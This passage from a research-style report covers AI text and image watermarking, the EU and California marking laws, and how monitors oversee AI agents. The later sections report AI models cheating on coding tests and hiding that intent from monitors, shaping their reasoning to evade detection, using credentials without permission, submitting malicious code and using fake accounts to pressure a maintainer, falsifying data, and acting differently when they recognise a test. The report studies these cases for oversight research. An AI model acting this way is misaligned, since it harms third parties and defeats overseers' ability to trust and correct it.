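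A more ambitious forger would try to learn which tokens the key favours and write marked text from scratch. Desyatirikov mentions such watermark stealing as one reason an attacker might first want to know whether a model has a watermark. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the green list depends on the previous token, there are 50,000 lists to learn. If the list depends on the previous four tokens, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸, though a forger would need only the common ones. Using more previous tokens therefore makes forgery harder, but it also makes the watermark easier to damage by editing.

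A genuine watermark can also mislead. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude to tidy up or translate their own drafts could end up with watermarked text. Anthropic replies that proofreading changes too few words to leave much of a watermark, but confirms that translations carry one because Claude chooses every word. The detector can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. A school that bans AI essays but allows translation help would therefore need more evidence than a watermark.

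### Watermarks on images

Google and OpenAI both put SynthID watermarks on the images their models generate, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (2026). The watermarks have to survive changes that have no equivalent in text, such as compression, cropping and screenshots. Someone can also photograph a screen, which makes a new image file with none of the original metadata. This is physically the same act as a replay attack on a face recogniser.

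Zhang and colleagues report that their attack also removed two image watermarks with only minor loss of quality. The result is from 2023 and covers only schemes with public code, so it is weak evidence about the products in use now.

Buyers of face anti-spoofing software can compare products against a fixed limit, such as NIST's, but watermarks have no such limit yet. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) tells companies to test whether their marks survive compression, cropping, printing and scanning, and deliberate tampering, without setting a maximum error rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, each company may use its own.

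### Marking laws in Europe and California

The code helps companies comply with Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way and make them detectable as artificial. The duty began on 2 August 2026. A later amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*), so the duty now covers both old and new systems.

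The European Commission published the code on 10 June 2026. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, formally judged it adequate on 8 and 9 July. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it meets the law. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and the Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among them.

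For images, audio, video and text inside files such as PDFs, the code generally requires both digitally signed metadata and a hidden watermark. Metadata is easy to remove, but altering it breaks the signature. A watermark is harder to remove, but it can survive changes that make it misleading.

Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and texts under 200 tokens, or about 150 words, are exempt. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, says watermarking harms quality only in shorter texts. Length also affects detection. In the green-list example, an unedited 200-token text passed the threshold comfortably, but the half-edited one did not.

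Companies must also provide a free detector. For plain text, they may temporarily restrict it to verified experts, such as journalists, researchers and regulators, because its results may be unreliable and mislead the public. The restriction also improves security by giving attackers less feedback, but it may prevent a student accused of using AI from running the test. By 2 February 2027, companies must make their detectors work together in some way, so that people don't have to try each one in turn.

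The code treats detectors that work without a mark as optional, because its drafters didn't consider them mature enough to meet the law's requirements. The best commercial detectors do well on plain AI text, but the rules also cover images, video and deliberately disguised content, where such detectors do much worse.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect at about the same time as the EU rules. It requires embedded data in AI-generated images and audio (Maxwell, 2026, *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images*). The state passed the law in 2024 and amended it in 2025 to add duties for large online platforms, sites that host generative models, and makers of cameras and other recording devices.

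The law originally applied only to providers with more than a million monthly users. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that a further amendment, SB 1000, removed that threshold on 30 September 2026 with immediate effect. The law now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system publicly accessible in California.

### What a missing mark means

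Watermarks and trusted cameras both depend on control of the source, but a camera signature identifies genuine pictures, while a watermark identifies artificial text. A bank can therefore reject every picture that lacks a signature, and an attacker has to obtain a valid one to fool it. A teacher can't reject every text that lacks a watermark, because human writing has none either, so a student only has to use a model that doesn't add one.

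Language models that don't watermark their text are easy to get. The green-list scheme and SynthID-Text both add the watermark when the program chooses the next token, and they leave the model itself unchanged. Anyone who downloads and runs an open-weight model controls that step and can leave the watermark out. Researchers have also trained models to produce a watermark without any extra program, but anyone who has the weights can train the model further, which may weaken the watermark.

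Suppose, for illustration, that AI wrote 400 of 1,000 essays, 280 of those came from watermarked models, and the detector finds 90% of the marks. It flags 252 essays. AI also wrote 148 of the other 748, so an unflagged essay still has a 20% chance of being AI-written. If half of the students who used watermarked models switch to unmarked ones, the detector flags only 126 essays, and the chance that an unflagged essay is AI-written rises to 31%, even though the detector still finds 90% of the marks.

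## What does this predict for monitors of stronger models?

Watermarks fail when someone uses a generator that doesn't add them. A company monitoring its own AI model avoids this problem because it runs both the generator and the detector. The detector here is a monitor, a model or program that reads another model's actions, outputs or reasoning and flags misbehaviour. Companies now let models work for hours as agents that run programs, edit files and use websites with little supervision. Nobody can read everything these agents do, so another model usually reads it first.

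OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system. The first layer is a set of activation probes, small classifiers that read the numbers inside a model as it works. The next layers are a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigative agent, and an automated investigation. People handle the response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic, and has people try to get past it.

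### How far the comparison goes

| Face anti-spoofing | Monitoring | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Printer, mask maker or deepfake program | The monitored model | The developer trains and runs it |
| PAD algorithm | The monitor | It can read reasoning and internal activity as well as output |
| Presentation attack | Misbehaviour | The model may not be trying to deceive anyone |
| Genuine user | Ordinary work | An honest mistake can look like sabotage |
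| Benchmark recordings | Test scenarios | The model may recognise a test |

The two kinds of error carry over directly. A monitor can miss misbehaviour, as a PAD algorithm can accept a mask, and it can flag ordinary work, as a PAD algorithm can reject a customer. The other rows match less closely. Most of the differences help the defender, but a model, unlike a printed photo, may be able to recognise a test.

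### New kinds of misbehaviour

A monitor can be tested on a kind of misbehaviour only after someone has thought of it and staged it, so test sets for monitors tend to be narrow, like datasets of masks. Face anti-spoofing detectors did much worse on kinds of attack that were absent from their training data. If monitors are similar, their scores on known misbehaviour will overstate how well they catch new kinds.

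The best evidence so far comes from tests of models rather than of monitors. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Employees saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests, much as new attacks led to new benchmarks in face anti-spoofing. We can't tell from this episode what share of the new failures a monitor would have missed.

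A monitor may still generalise better than a face detector, because it can be a general-purpose language model. Such a model doesn't need examples of every kind of misbehaviour, because it can check whether an action fits what the user asked for. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used models as judges to look for problems in ChatGPT conversations where the user's mood got worse. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. Without a list of failures to look for, the judges found problems, including some that users apparently hadn't noticed.

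More capable judges also did better. On a test set labelled by human experts, GPT-5 beat the older o3, which beat the still older o1, both at finding real problems without false alarms and at estimating their severity. Models with greater general capability also tended to be better at recognising AI-written text. But most of the failures in Sheahan's examples were ordinary ones, such as wrong information about an earthquake or a spreadsheet macro that deleted too much. The judge could also use the user's reaction as a clue, which it wouldn't have when monitoring an agent working alone overnight.

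Monitors also face a version of the makeup problem, because whether an action counts as misbehaviour can depend on permission or intent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a model released in September 2026, gives an example. A user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra found a service's secret token and used it to read messages as that service. This would have been normal debugging with the owner's permission, but the conversation contained no such permission. Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a task, is even harder to identify, because a monitor that sees only the poor result can't easily tell it from a lack of ability.

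### Can a weaker model oversee a stronger one?

A developer may trust an old model more than a new one, and old models are usually weaker. So a monitor may have to judge work it could not have done itself.

An early experiment tested a related question about training. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained a strong model on labels from a weak one, then measured how much of the gap between them the strong model recovered:

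gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

The student is the strong model trained on weak labels, and the ceiling is the same model trained on correct ones. If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered 60% of the gap. In the experiments, strong models usually did better than their supervisors, so they didn't just copy the supervisors' mistakes. When training included an extra term that favoured the student's own confident answers, GPT-4 with a supervisor only about as good as GPT-2 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This is encouraging for training strong monitors on imperfect labels. But the students weren't trying to exploit their supervisors' errors, so we can't infer much from this result about an uncooperative model.

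Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested direct contests between an overseer and a model trying to defeat it. They rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

E_G is the overseer's rating in a particular game, and E_H is its opponent's rating. With equal ratings, each side wins half the time. An overseer rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

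They then compared these ratings with general ability, measured by public votes on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. The last column of the table gives the estimated success rate when the opponent starts 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of more general ability | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters barely change | 51.7 |
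| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group discussion | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5 |
| Backdoor Code | Find a fault planted in a program | Both sides improve, attackers faster | 10.0 |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Overseers improve, escaping AIs barely change | 9.4 |

The outcome depends on who has the advantage at the start and who gains more from extra ability. In Wargames, the trend favours the overseer, but the overseer's success rate is the lowest of any game, presumably because the starting position favours escape. Debate is the only game in which the overseer wins about half the time. How developers set up the contest therefore matters a lot, much as a short-wave infrared camera gives a face detector an advantage that a better algorithm might not.

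The success rates assume nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose the overseer has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal ability, and each point of general ability adds one point in the game. If the target is 400 points more capable, a single step succeeds half the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, the chance that all succeed drops to 52%, because there are more chances to fail.

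These percentages come from lines fitted to the game results, and the one for Backdoor Code is hard to reconcile with those results. Even the strongest attackers barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest overseers. More capable attackers did better mainly because more of their backdoors worked, and their working backdoors were no more likely to escape notice than those from weaker models. The programs were short, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person, so real software could be harder to check. Engels and colleagues also used models from 2025 or earlier. The broad pattern, that oversight gets harder as the gap grows but some tasks favour the overseer, is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

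### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act or answer. This gives a monitor a written account of how the model reached its action or answer, a kind of evidence that face detectors never had.

In 2025 Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4o to monitor a stronger model that was learning to write code. The stronger model sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem, and its reasoning often included the plan to do so. GPT-4o caught far more of the cheating when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the actions. A weaker monitor can therefore do well against a stronger model if the stronger model writes down what it is doing.

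Later that year, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposed two measures of how useful the reasoning is. Legibility is whether a person can follow it, and coverage is whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. Several leading models of the time scored highly on both. But the measures describe how a model reasons by default, and Emmons and colleagues warn that they can't replace tests on models trying to evade a monitor.

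OpenAI measures monitorability more directly, with a set of tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. A model does a task, and a monitor answers a question about what it did. Some tests plant a hint and ask whether it influenced the answer. Others ask which steps the model took, or whether it cheated. The score is

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

where TPR is the share of real cases that the monitor catches and TNR is the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 95% scores 0.855. One that flags everything scores zero, because it clears nothing.

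OpenAI used this method to compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor's score was lower for Astra at most reasoning lengths when it saw only the reasoning, and was also lower when it saw everything. The score was higher for Astra when the monitor saw only actions and outputs, although in one test this was because Astra was worse at hiding a violation.

The decline occurred mainly because Astra wrote less. Its reasoning was often short or nearly empty. The difference from Sol mostly disappeared when both models reasoned at length, though it remained in a few tests. In one set of health questions, a planted hint shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a plausible explanation that didn't involve the hint.

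This comparison comes close to the measurement of decay described earlier, because the monitor stayed the same while the monitored model changed. However, the monitor was Sol, and its own style of reasoning may simply have been easier for it to interpret. A fairer test would add a monitor unrelated to either model.

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, suggest that the length of task Astra can complete without written reasoning may also have grown about tenfold. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that another company's model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

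Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks, pairs ordinary problems with instructions about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The table shows how often each model followed the instruction when its reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long.

| Model | Instructions followed (%) |
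|---|---:|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9 |

A low score is better for safety here, since a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to leave out the incriminating parts. When OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, the model sometimes succeeded, mostly against monitors that had access only to its reasoning. In the main sabotage test, a sensitive monitor given everything missed almost nothing. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning for a difficult task inside unrelated text. So monitors are weakest when the model doesn't need to write anything to misbehave.

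The causes are disputed. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that some new designs would hide part of a model's reasoning by having it reason in numbers instead of words. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's design alarmed safety experts for this reason. OpenAI is quite confident that the design did not cause the increase in control, which it links to Astra's greater ability to work without written reasoning. If OpenAI is right, the problem will probably grow as models improve, whichever design they use. Fortune also reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide technical standard for keeping reasoning readable, and warned that other companies might go further than OpenAI.

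### What happens when training penalises flagged reasoning

Baker and colleagues used a monitor to detect a model's plans to cheat, and penalised the model for those plans during training. A little of this training reduced cheating. With more of it, the model kept cheating but stopped stating its intention, so the monitor no longer detected the cheating.

Penalizing a model during training whenever a monitor flags it works like an adaptive attack that the developer runs by accident. Attackers who could see a face detector's scores used them to improve their fakes, and the penalty gives a model the same sort of feedback over a huge number of attempts. Honest work and well-hidden cheating both avoid the penalty because the monitor can't distinguish them, so a drop in alarms is weak evidence that the model has improved.

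Developers can avoid this by keeping the monitor's verdicts out of training. Operators of face checks can't do the same, because attackers decide what to learn from. OpenAI lists monitoring without encouraging evasion as one of its aims, but keeping verdicts out of training may not be enough. OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra's training put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning, yet Astra's control over its reasoning increased during that training. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* left open which kinds of indirect pressure matter, and the question is still unresolved.

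### Logs, internal activity and control of the model

A bank that discovers an impostor months later may not have kept the video, but AI developers can record everything an agent does and search the records again when they learn what to look for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in July 2026 and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet.

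The search had missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August. They included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage scanned for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. In the second, Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

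Complete logs made it possible to find an old incident, but only after seven months. A better detector would not have found it sooner, because nobody had run the search on the right files. In the race model from the face record, response time includes the time taken to notice an attack, which here was most of the total. Coverage was also a concern in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), an outside test that found several previously unknown weaknesses. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools, including training runs and tests.

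Developers can also look inside the model by using probes to read its activations, the numbers it computes while it works, whereas a face detector can't examine the intentions of the person holding the photo. Lindsey argues that looking inside the model has become more urgent because written reasoning may become less informative. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

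The biggest advantage may be that developers can change the model itself. A bank can't make printers leave larger dots, but an AI company can retrain a model that misbehaves or give it clearer instructions. UK AISI put Astra in simulated security exercises where internet access appeared to be available by accident. Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out using it more explicitly. This small change in wording prevented most of the attacks, leaving fewer for a monitor to catch.

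### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a printed photo, which behaves the same way in a laboratory as at a bank, a model may behave differently if something in the task suggests that it is being tested. The Decoder reported that a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research found signs of this, which cast doubt on the study's own results.

The effect is easy to express. If a model recognises a share r of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is

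measured rate = (1 − r) × m₁ + r × m₂

where m₁ is its rate when it takes the situation to be real and m₂ is its rate when it recognises a test. Suppose that m₁ is 2% and m₂ is zero. If the model recognises half the tests, the measured rate is 1%, which is wrong by a factor of two. If it recognises 95% of them, the measured rate is 0.1%, and the test has become nearly useless. The error can also go the other way. A model that takes more risks when it thinks that nobody real can get hurt will look worse in tests than in use.

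An incident in July 2026 shows why it is hard to tell which applies. UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise on a simulated network, with internet access enabled and some safeguards disabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but nobody was harmed.

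*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the exercise in simulated copies. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that telling Mythos 5 the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

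The model's belief that it was in a test therefore doesn't seem to explain its behaviour well, and may have been closer to an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. They warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder, since a monitor may accept a bad argument. They recommend that testers treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

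Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they more often said they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Both could contribute, and the replays alone can't separate their effects.

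Astra's results raise the same difficulty. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test (0.17%), while Sol did so in 36 of 100. That difference would normally be strong evidence of improvement, but across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour don't provide substantial evidence either way.

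One remedy is to make tests from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents, and had Astra and Sol each redo the last part of every task with simulated tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of runs, and Sol did in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every case in which either model mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol.

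This is better evidence than an invented scenario can give, but it has two limitations. Leaving out the cases where a model mentions a test doesn't remove those where it recognises one without saying so. The figures are also counts of alarms, so they depend on the monitor as well as the model. Astra's true rate could equal Sol's only if the monitor caught less than half as large a share of Astra's misbehaviour as of Sol's. That seems unlikely for serious actions such as deleting data, which are visible whether or not the model explains them, but more plausible for subtle deception.

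### Predictions and how to test them

| Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| A monitor scores higher on known misbehaviour than on new kinds | Indirect: tests before deployment missed new failures, but the monitors' own loss is unmeasured |
| A fixed monitor gets worse when the monitored model changes | Mixed: for Astra, scores fell with reasoning or full access and rose with actions alone |
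| Monitors that see both reasoning and actions do better than those that see only actions | Good: OpenAI found this in 2025 and again in 2026 |
| Penalising flagged reasoning lowers alarms more than misbehaviour | Good, but mainly from one set of experiments |
| Test results become less informative as models recognise more tests | Partial: recognition is rising, but its effect on behaviour is disputed |

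The first prediction would be fairly easy to test. OpenAI sorts misbehaviour into 11 categories, and its engineers could leave out one at a time, as Liu and colleagues did with masks and makeup. The test would cover only kinds of misbehaviour that somebody has already named, so the true loss could be larger.

For the second, a company could run the frozen-detector test described earlier, with old monitors in place of old face detectors. AI companies are in a better position to do this than the US government was in its face tests, because they own both the monitors and the models and have the recordings.

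Random audits could catch what neither test does, but serious misbehaviour is rare. If a monitor misses one serious case in every 10,000 transcripts, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding one. They would also have to recognise it, so for subtle cases a second, independent monitor may have to read most of the transcripts.
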